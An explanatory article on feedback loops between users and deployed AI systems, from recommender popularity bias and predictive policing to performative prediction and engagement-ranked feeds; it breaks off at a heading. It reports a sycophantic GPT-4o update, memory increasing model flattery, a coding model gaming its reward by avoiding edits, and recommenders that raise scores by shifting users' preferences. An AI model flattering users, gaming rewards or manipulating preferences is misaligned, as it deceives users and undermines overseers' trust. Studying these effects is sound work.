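# Feedback loops between users and deployed AI systems

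## How a loop between users and an AI system works

In a feedback loop between users and an AI system, the system's output changes what people do, believe or feel, and that change alters what the system produces later. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tried an update of its GPT-4o model on a small number of users. They liked it, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives as the reason for releasing it to everyone. Three days after completing the release, the company began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

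### The parts of a loop

Any such loop requires four steps. The system produces an output, the output affects a person, the product records some of what the person then does, and the record leads to a change in the system.

Recommender systems, the older example, are software that chooses and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. They largely determine what people see, read and watch online, according to *Better Feeds* (2025), a report from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University. Social media platforms rank items mostly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click on, reply to or share them (Cunningham, *Ranking by Engagement*, 2023). When the software puts a video at the top of the page, more people watch it, partly because of its position. The platform logs those views, and the next version of the model, trained on that log, predicts still more viewing.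 *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) defines the loop this way, with users' choices supplying the training data and the trained system influencing their next choices.

An assistant is a chatbot built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. In an assistant's feedback loop, the output is a reply, and its effect may be a changed opinion, a better mood, or a task that the person no longer does alone. The record consists of user signals such as a thumbs-up, a complaint, another message, or a return the next day.

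The log of a person's behavior may not accurately reflect how the system's output affected them. Someone may change their mind without leaving any trace in the log, or click many times on a topic that never interested them much. It therefore matters whether the output changed the person, the log, or both.

### What the output changes

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the loops in them into five kinds, based on which component the system's decision feeds back into.

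| Kind of loop | What the output changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, who give it up, so new training data contain fewer of their voices |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The system's information about the person | Viewing time goes into a user's profile, although the recommender picked what there was to view |
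| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan |
| Outcome | The result that the system tries to predict | A borrower rated as risky pays more interest and therefore defaults more often |

Shifts in belief, emotional dependence and loss of skill are all individual loops, because they change the person. They are easy to confuse with sampling loops, which change who uses the system. If using an agreeable chatbot makes people enjoy agreement more, average approval of agreeable replies goes up. The average also goes up if nobody changes but the users who dislike flattery leave. A company can't tell these apart from averages alone and would need to follow the same people over time.

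Several kinds of feedback loop usually run at once, and people may also react to the system deliberately. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people change their behaviour to get a better decision, as when applicants drill for an admissions test without becoming better prepared for college.

Feedback loops can correct errors as well as cause harm. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend, and switched on one kind of loop at a time. With a sampling loop, the less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. With an individual loop, users' interests polarised. With a feature loop, the recommender began by underestimating one group's interest, but the loop removed the error because each round brought in accurate new information. These results follow from the simulation's rules. The polarisation, for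 instance, depends on the assumption that every decision to show or withhold the item pulls the user's interest the same way.

### Four ways of closing the loop

The classification covers what a system does to its users and their data. In turn, users can affect the system in four ways, which differ greatly in speed and in who controls them.

**Conversation and memory.** The quickest path needs no training, because an assistant's reply depends on the text it is given, including the earlier conversation. Many products also store a summary of what they know about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice with and without context from those conversations. Sycophancy, meaning affirmation at the expense of accuracy or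 good judgement, was higher when the model had a memory profile of the user: by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some of the effect may depend little on the particular user, since two of the models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations that involved no user (Llama 4 Scout by 15%, Gemini by 9%).

**Retraining on user data.** Developers routinely retrain recommenders on data from their users. For assistants, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first collect people's judgements of competing responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people will prefer. The assistant then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less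 likely. The judgements can come from paid raters, but this process forms a loop with users only when the feedback comes from the users themselves.

It is hard to tell from outside how often that happens. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies that six large American developers had in force in May 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. In August 2026, Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* described some services that ask permission first and others that train on chats unless the user opts out. A policy that allows training on chats doesn't show whether the developer rewards the model for responses users liked or just trains it on their text, and only the first feeds users' approval back into the model.

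In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, updates its coding model Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from people's sessions with the model, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it for regressions and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours. At one point, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Editing rates fell until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

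**Selection by the company.** In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product, compares their behaviour and keeps the version that did best. This can shape the product even if the company never trains on user data. If developers keep picking the variant with the highest ratings or the most return visits, the product moves towards whatever raises those numbers, regardless of why they made the variants. Companies use feeds ranked by engagement partly because of such tests. According to Cunningham, users who get these feeds come back more over the long run than users who get posts in chronological order. An A/B test is good evidence that a version changes behaviour, but it covers only the behaviour the company chose to measure and only the period of the test.

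Users can also switch between AI systems. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers. If each developer then trains on feedback from its own customers, the products could become more different even if no one intends it.

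### Loop gain

Whether a loop levels off or runs away depends on how much of a change survives one trip round it. This fraction is the loop gain. A made-up example shows how much turns on it. Let x be the strength of some tendency, say an assistant's agreeableness on an arbitrary scale. Each round adds 10 units from outside the loop, and a share g of the existing level carries over:

x(t+1) = 10 + g·x(t), starting from x(0) = 0

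| Round | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 65.1 | 159.4 |
| In the end | 20 | 100 | no limit |

For any positive g below 1, the level settles at 10/(1 − g), so a gain of 0.9 turns a push of 10 into a final level of 100. Above 1, the level keeps growing. After three rounds, the levels are still similar, at 27.1 for a gain of 0.9 and 33.1 for a gain of 1.1, so growth over a few rounds doesn't show that the gain exceeds 1. The difference is in the size of the steps, which shrink at 0.9 (10, 9, 8.1) and grow at 1.1 (10, 11, 12.1).

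The same equation turns up in the theory of retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the ones with high predictions more prominently. Actual watch time is then partly a response to the video's quality, which the model can't influence, and partly a response to the prediction. If f(t) is the model's prediction in round t, and f* is the stable part, retraining gives

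f(t+1) = α·f* + β·f(t)

so β plays the role of g. Hardt shows that two successive updates are enough to work β out, by comparing the step sizes as above. He also shows that a developer can tame a gain above 1. A penalty δ on large predictions divides the gain by 1 + δ, so that a penalty of 0.5 would bring 1.1 down to about 0.73. Under conditions like these, a platform where clicks are 90% display ranking and 10% item quality still ends up ranking by quality.

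This result is more hopeful than most writing on feedback loops, but it depends on its assumptions. Every kind of item has to stay in circulation, and the shortcut for finding β fails if the public's tastes or responsiveness drift in the meantime, as they surely do. The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that the stable signal is good. For example, retraining will converge on flattery if that is what people reliably like regardless of what the model does.

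Gain can also be negative. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, gives the example of a navigation service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then fill (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). With g = −0.5, the toy example swings from 10 to 5 to 7.5 and settles near 6.7. The survey's central theorem gives a similar condition for far more complicated models. Retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. But settling doesn't show that the model has learned what people want. It can also become accurate by steering people towards what it predicts, and in both cases the data no longer contradict it once it settles.

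Most public claims about "spirals" between people and AI assume a gain above 1, which nobody has measured, and the formal work often has to assume it too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that a group of people and an AI system that learn from each other will lock in to a confident false belief if the loop is self-amplifying. In a group of 101, this happens if the people and the AI each discount the other's reported beliefs by a factor of less than ten. The theorem assumes these trust levels, and it leaves open how far fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge would correct the false belief. Real quantities also have limits. For example, an assistant's rate of agreement can't exceed 100%. Pagan and colleagues note that saturation can stabilise a loop that amplifies at first.

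### Evidence in both directions

To show that a loop exists, one or more studies must establish both that the system changes its users and that the change in users alters the system. Many studies establish only one of these. Jain and colleagues measured how a user's history changes a model's answers, but did not test whether more agreeable answers then changed the users. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes how users' reactions affected the model, but does not measure how the model's flattery affected users. An experiment that finds people more confident after talking to a chatbot shows an effect on users, but does not by itself show that this effect changes the chatbot.

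Törnberg and colleagues come closer than most, and they say clearly what is missing. Besides the evidence on who chooses which product, they trained copies of the same model on simulated feedback, 90% from one party's supporters and 10% from the other's. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of unseen, politically divisive questions, depending on the model family. The researchers linked the two findings with a simulation. In its standard setting, each model moves 5% of the way towards its audience's average opinion per round and 1% of the way back towards neutral. A model therefore moves further from the centre only while its audience's average opinion is more than 1.2 times as far from the centre as the model is. Whether real audiences sort themselves that sharply depends on how well people notice political differences between models. Across the plausible range of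 that ability, the simulated differences grew in some cases and shrank in others.

*Social Physics* (2026) points out that deployed products often run without an untreated control group, which makes this difficult to settle. Törnberg and colleagues propose a direct test for their own case, in which people choose between the unlabeled models that the two kinds of feedback produced.

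## Systems that learn only from what they chose to show

The simplest feedback loop doesn't require users' preferences to change. A video platform collects data on how people react to the videos it showed, but not on how they would have reacted to the ones it held back. A video with an early lead is therefore shown more often, which adds to its recorded views and widens the lead. The lead may have come from quality, luck or a bias in older data, and view counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

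### Two equally good videos

The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how luck alone can make one option much more popular than another. Suppose videos A and B are equally good, and an urn starts with one ball for each. The platform draws a ball at random, shows the matching video, then returns the ball with another of the same kind to record the viewing.

If A comes up first, it has two of the three balls, and its chance of the next showing rises to 2/3. After two viewings A may have had both, one or neither, and each of these results has a probability of 1/3. The pattern continues. Any particular order in which A gets k of n viewings has the probability

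k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two leaves 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. In the long run, A's share of the views settles somewhere between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. There is a 20% chance that one of two identical videos ends up with more than 90% of the views.

On average, the urn preserves an imbalance that arises by chance. If A holds 70% of the balls, the next ball goes to A with a probability of 70%, so its expected share stays at 70% and the loop gain is exactly 1. Each new ball also changes the share less as the urn fills up, so the share settles roughly where early luck put it. More data at the start reduces the effect of luck. If each video begins with ten balls, the standard deviation of A's final share is 11 percentage points, compared with 29 when each begins with one.

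The result depends heavily on how the platform picks.

| What the platform shows | A's long-run share of views |
| --- | --- |
| A video drawn in proportion to its balls | Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely |
| Always the leader | 0 or 1, with a 50% chance of each |
| The leader 90% of the time, a random video 10% | 5% or 95%, with a 50% chance of each |
| A proportional draw 90% of the time, a random video 10% | One half |

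If the platform always shows the leader, a coin toss decides the first showing and the other video is not shown after that. Adding some random showings guarantees the loser 5% of the views, but the winner of the coin toss keeps its lead. Combined with proportional draws, random showings bring the share back to one half, but very slowly. The expected lead shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of balls, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many balls. If A leads by 80 balls to 20, the expected split narrows to 65 to 35 only when the urn holds roughly 100,000 balls.

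Random showings are more useful for measurement. Both videos appear equally often in the random tenth, so a platform that analyses those showings separately can tell that people like them equally long before the total counts even out.

### Patrols that confirm themselves

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) applies the urn to software that uses crime records to decide where police patrol. In the model, one officer visits one of two areas each day. The probability of visiting an area equals its share of the balls, and any crime found there adds a ball for that area. If the areas have equal crime rates, the software's final estimate is as arbitrary as the split between the two videos. But if the rates are 10% and 11%, the software ends up sending the officer only to the area with the higher rate, because each visit there adds slightly more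 balls on average, which leads to more visits.

Their correction changes the data and leaves the software alone. If the officer spends 90% of days in area A, about nine in ten discoveries will come from A even when crime is equal. The remedy is to discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. When A holds a share s of the balls, the chances of adding a ball are then

for A: s × λ(A) × (1 − s)
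for B: (1 − s) × λ(B) × s

where λ is an area's crime rate. Both lines contain s(1 − s), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates.

Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations with data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated rates of drug crime, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the area with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the area with the second most. The uncorrected urn model sent every patrol to the first area, while the corrected one approached the right split. They also simulated the commercial product PredPol, whose predictions fluctuated wildly between runs. After they filtered the data, the predictions stayed around the right split but were still quite noisy. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the runaway effect but did not remove it.

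The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that residents report it at that rate. Real reporting varies by area and type of crime, which Ensign and colleagues warn might make their correction fail. They also did not observe the loop in a working police department.

### Popularity in simulated catalogues

In recommender systems, the corresponding problem is popularity bias, where the software recommends a few popular items very often and most others hardly at all. Outside researchers can rarely watch a platform retrain its models, so most of what they know about this loop comes from simulations.

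In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at each step. Users chose partly by what they expected to enjoy and partly by an item's position in the list. The researchers measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When they trained the recommenders only once, the overlap rose a little and then fell back to the ideal recommender's level. When they retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing for every recommender except one that recommended at random, and users got no more benefit from what they consumed.

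Users who benefited least from the recommendations generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because the model's compressed description of users fits them badly. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to offset the system's influence on it made users less alike and increased the benefit to them.

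A simulation that started with real ratings gave similar results. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) used about a million film ratings by 6,040 people on the website MovieLens. They generated recommendations, had simulated users accept some of them (more often those near the top), added the resulting ratings to the data and retrained. They ran this cycle 20 times. With all three algorithms they tried, the recommendations shifted towards more popular films on average and covered less of the catalogue.

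Their formula for one round explains the growth. If the recommended films are more popular than the average film in the data by an amount θ, then adding K new ratings to a log of size D raises the log's average popularity by

Kθ / (D + K)

The next recommendations start from that higher level. One round makes little difference when the log is already long. The growth continues only while the algorithm keeps favouring films more popular than the log's average.

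Women were a minority of MovieLens users and had supplied about a quarter of the ratings. In the simulation, their recorded tastes changed more than men's did and moved towards the initial average of all users, which mostly reflected men's tastes. Mansoury and colleagues stress that these changes are in the system's record, and that people's actual tastes may not have changed. A woman whose profile fills up with films popular among men may still like the same films as before, but the system becomes worse at finding them for her.

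In simulations, how much the loop narrows people's choices depends on how freely users can depart from the recommendations. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated users who accepted every recommendation and gave it exactly the rating the system predicted. The variety of recommended films, measured as the average distance between them on 1,128 descriptive tags, fell about 7% in ten rounds, from 6.75 to 6.30. The researchers also found no way for a single user to restore variety by changing only their own ratings. But the simulated ratings add no information beyond the system's own predictions, so the simulation leaves out the main way real users could correct the system.

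*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) varied how much simulated users adopt the recommender. The variety in each user's consumption fell over time with every algorithm and dataset tested. The level of adoption mainly changed how much variety there was at the start and had little effect on the later decline. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly robust in simulations, but its size on a real platform is unknown.

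Concentration isn't always a fault. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that the same loop can bring a very good item to more people. Concentration is harmful in the urn example because one video comes to dominate even though the two are equally good.

### When the interests move too

In all these models, people's tastes stay fixed while the record drifts. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let tastes change too. They write μ(t, a) for a user's interest in item a at time t, which is large and positive if the user likes the item and negative if they dislike it. Each showing can change that interest. In their simulations, a click and a showing without a click usually push it in opposite directions.

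They call a user's interests degenerate if the distance from their starting point, ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖, grows without limit. This distance combines the changes in interest across all items. In the weak form, it exceeds any given limit at some point but may fall back below it. In the strong form, it eventually stays above any given limit.

The definition lets them separate two ideas that people often confuse. They use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest, and "filter bubble" only for the system's selection of limited content. To study the echo chamber alone, they remove the system's choice and show one item forever. Interest then degenerates weakly under mild conditions. It must have some chance of rising whenever it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling whenever it is below. If the steps also have a maximum size and the average push away from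 the middle never fades, the degeneracy is strong.

The simplest case looks like the equation for loop gain:

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b

Here 1 + k is the gain. If k is positive, interest generally diverges exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, as it might be when people tire of a subject, interest settles. Jiang and colleagues don't establish which case describes real people, and they point out that nobody can observe interest directly.

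The recommender determines how fast a user's interest drifts. In the main simulation, it chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Interest drifted under all five recommenders compared, and it drifted faster when the recommender had perfect knowledge of the user than when it learned by trial and error. Drift was slowest with random recommendations, which spread the showings over many items and so gave each item fewer chances to change the user.

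Exploration, or showing items whose appeal is still uncertain, slows the drift for the same reason, but not always. When the researchers added a little noise to the system given the user's exact interests, the drift sped up because the noise led it to especially self-reinforcing items. More noise then slowed the drift.

A growing pool of items helps because a system that runs forever on a fixed pool must show at least one item infinitely often. If new items arrive fast enough, the system can limit how many times anyone sees each one, and so limit how far interest in any single item moves. In the simulations, however, the two recommenders with perfect knowledge kept returning to the same favourites, and interest degenerated no matter how fast the pool grew.

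### What live platforms have found

Engineers at Pinterest, a site where over half a billion people save and search for images, describe the loop in their own product. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, report that its models predicted too little engagement for new items and too much for old ones. New items then got fewer showings, which left even less data about them for the next round of training. The problem was partly that an item's past engagement is such a good predictor that a model can come to rely on it too much. The engineers therefore hid some of those figures at random during training, which made the model use an item's content more. They also added a bonus to each item's ranking score:

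bonus = α / √(1 + β × showings)

The bonus is largest for an item that nobody has seen and shrinks as data come in. The parameter α sets its size, and β sets how quickly it fades.

Pinterest compared users who got all the changes with a group that it kept on the old system. The first group's engagement with little-tested items was 37% higher on the home feed, 27% higher among related items and 13% higher in search. These differences are good evidence that the old system had underrated items people would have liked. The number of successful content providers also rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025, but other changes over that period may have contributed.

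Exploration means showing users untested items, some of which will be bad. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that this can reduce engagement in the short term while widening the pool of items worth recommending. The loss in engagement depends on how well a platform explores. In a live test, the method in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) enlarged that pool by 10% with fewer exploratory showings, and user satisfaction went up. Another remedy is to correct for the advantage of a high position on the page. When *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) tested such a correction, the recorded popularity of items became less skewed, as expected in theory.

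The most complete evidence comes from an experiment that a short-video platform in China ran for about a week in spring 2022 to encourage users to go to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied it in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The platform had 28 celebrities record short sleep reminders, and between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the ranking scores of those videos for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the rest.

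Late-night use in the boosted group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been stuck in what they call an inaction zone, where it had shown some users so little celebrity content that it never collected enough reactions to revise its low estimate of their interest. The reminders supplied those reactions, and the recommender began to show more of the same kind of content.

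Random assignment shows that the boost caused the extra use, but how it did so is less certain. People who enjoyed a reminder might have looked for more celebrity videos themselves, which would have changed the log in much the same way. The researchers' evidence on how feeds changed, and for which users, favours the recommender as the cause, but they could not switch off its learning to test this.

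So live data support the mechanism in the simulations. Platforms lack information about what they don't show, and showing it changes what they recommend later. None of these live studies measured the steady narrowing over many rounds that the simulations predict. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* attributes the general shortage of such evidence to limited access to companies' data and short observation periods. The platforms that publish results already explore, so they may be poor examples of what happens without exploration.

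### Users who leave

A system can also lose information because people stop using it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service whose users come from several groups. In each round, the larger the model's errors for a group, the fewer of its members stay. New members also arrive, and the company retrains the model on its current users. Because ordinary training minimises the average error, a group that shrinks counts for less, gets worse service and shrinks further.

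This can happen even when the groups start out equal. In one of their examples, one group wants the answer −1 and the other wants +1, but the model must give everyone the same number. With equal groups, it answers 0. Each person's error is the squared distance between the answer they want and the one they get, and the share who stay is e^(−error), or about 37% at the start.

Suppose the second group grows by a small fraction x and the first shrinks by the same fraction. Retraining moves the answer to x, which changes the error to about 1 − 2x for the second group and 1 + 2x for the first. Retention therefore rises by a fraction of about 2x in the larger group and falls by as much in the smaller one. Combined with the original imbalance of x, this produces an imbalance of about 3x among the users who stay. Balanced new arrivals dilute this to (3/e)·x, or about 1.10x, at the start of the next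 round. Because the loop gain is above 1, the equal split is unstable, and any small imbalance eventually leaves the model serving mainly one group.

Hashimoto and colleagues paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using autocomplete systems. The tweets were in either African-American English or Standard American English, and the systems had learned from different mixtures of the two. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers put these answers into their model to simulate who would stay. Their remedy, called distributionally robust optimisation, ignores examples with small errors during training and gives extra weight to those with the largest errors. In the simulation it raised retention for the minority dialect from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority. The company does not need to know who belongs to which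 group, but the method can also give extra weight to junk data, which produce large errors.

This is partial evidence for the loop. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and people who say they would quit may not do so. The effect of their departure on later models was entirely simulated.

### When retraining settles

The general theory of such loops began with *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), three years before Hardt and Mendler-Dünner surveyed the field. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

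θ(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average error on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its deployment produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model.

Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities. The first, ε, is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The second, β, limits how abruptly the slope of the training error can change when the data or the parameters change. The third, γ, is how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. The central theorem considers two different starting models and shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between them by at most

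εβ/γ

If this number is below 1, the models move closer together each round and retraining converges on a single stable point. The number is an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is 1 or more, retraining may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases where it never does.

One of their examples reproduces the earlier equation for loop gain exactly. A model predicts a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and retraining gives

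θ(t+1) = μ + ε·θ(t)

where μ is the part of the bias that the model does not influence. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, retraining from zero gives 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and settles near 0.143. Yet the model with the smallest error on the data it brings about has θ = 0.25. A bolder prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining does not find this model, because each round treats the latest data as given.

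The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. The urn violates this assumption because it keeps every old ball. Jiang and colleagues' users violate it too, because their interests carry over from one step to the next. The theorem also requires a training objective with a single, well-defined minimum, which the large neural networks in current products generally lack.

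Later work removes some of these restrictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that update a model continually reach a form of stability, however strongly the data respond to the model. This stability applies to a random mixture of all the models released along the way, not necessarily to any single one. A company might have to release a great many models to reach it, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reduce that number.

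## Feeds ranked for engagement

Retraining can make a platform's predictions more accurate without making its feed better for its readers. The platform predicts what someone will do with a post, but it still has to decide how much weight to give a click, a reply or a minute of viewing. Platforms mostly rely on what people do, partly because users rarely say what they want.

### From predictions to a ranking

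For each post, the platform multiplies the predicted probability of each action a user might take by a fixed weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including whether someone would spend at least two minutes on a tweet. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

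Twitter, which became X that July, had just published part of its ranking code. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports the weights listed in an accompanying file. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Leaving out the other predicted actions, the score is

0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(retweet) + 27 × P(reply) + 75 × P(reply that the author answers)

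Suppose a user says in a survey that they want posts about local transport and don't want insults aimed at a political party. The probabilities below are invented.

| Action | Weight | Post explaining a new bus timetable | Post insulting a party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Retweet | 1 | 3% | 2% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
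| Total score | | 0.34 | 1.15 |

The insult scores more than three times as high, although the user is five times as likely to like the timetable post. Nearly all of the insult's score comes from replies, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one.

X released new ranking code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's code, counts about sixty predictions in it, including the chances that a user will mute, block or report the author or mark the post as not interesting. These signals can lower a post's score, but few people send them, so they need large weights. If 1% of users would mark the insult as not interesting and nobody would mark the timetable post, that action would need a weight of about −81 for the two posts to change places.

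### Why people watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a platform can harm its users while sincerely trying to please them. It compares the platform to a party host who sees an empty crisp bowl. The host may conclude that the guests want more, but some of them may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

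In their model, people act partly on impulse and partly on reflection. Each item has a probability p, which they call its moreishness, of triggering an impulse to go straight on to the next one. Without that impulse, the person considers whether to leave. Items are worth v on average until the person has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Further items are then worth nothing to them. With every item, the person gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

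A session therefore has a part that the person wants, followed by an overrun that lasts as long as the impulses do:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Change to the content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
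| Interest lasts longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Most engaging | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Any more moreish | 0.9 | above 0.833 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions of 14 items can give the user a benefit of 7 or of 1, and the platform can't tell which from session length alone. An A/B test on session length would count both changes as improvements. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, engagement rises until a visit is no longer worthwhile for the user, who then quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

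Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If an item's average value in the example rises by 0.4p, the user's benefit peaks at 6 when p = 0.5. Engagement keeps growing until p reaches about 0.9, where the benefit has fallen back to zero.

The model assumes that people can judge in advance whether a typical visit is worthwhile and stay away if it isn't. It leaves out how past use can change later enjoyment, which is central to theories of addiction. It also doesn't estimate how much real viewing is overrun.

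### Systems that gain by changing their users

In this model, people's tastes stay the same whatever the platform shows. But a system can also score better by changing what its users want, which is called a preference shift. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by altering its users or driving some away, much as a bolder prediction made the biased coin easier to predict. Developers don't have to intend this, because training can favour this behaviour whenever a system's effects on users influence its later scores.

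Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests of when this happens. In one, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and the basic version hardly ever did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, although the reward was unchanged. Those that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier moves, so the outer loop copied them.

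They also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always raised the user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own effects, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the news recommender. A company that compares versions of a feed over months and keeps the best performer is arguably also running an outer loop, though Krueger and colleagues did not study such a company.

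Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied recommenders trained on long-run engagement in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). If a platform has far more videos about football than about chess, a user who comes to prefer football will probably watch more. Training a recommender on the next year's clicks rewards it for encouraging that change even if it gets fewer clicks at first, whereas training it only on the next click does not. With simulated users, the recommender trained on long-run engagement moved everyone's preferences towards the same point. The one trained on the next click did so less strongly. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

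Their remedy begins before release. Developers use logs of past behaviour to train a model of how preferences change, then simulate what a new recommender would do to users. They compare the result with a path they consider safe, such as the drift under random recommendations. At each step, the penalty is

(value of the chosen item to the user as the recommender has shaped them) − (value of the same item to the user on the safe path)

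If the system has turned someone into a football fan, they value football videos far more than they otherwise would, so the penalty is large. By this measure, the long-horizon recommender was 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The method also penalises harmless changes that the developers didn't think to list as safe.

Both teams designed their simulated users so that preferences could shift. They showed that training can exploit such shifts where they exist, but Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had measured how often this happens in practice. To find out, a platform would have to randomly assign real users to a long-horizon or short-horizon recommender, then measure their preferences independently of their clicks.

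### What Twitter's ranking promoted

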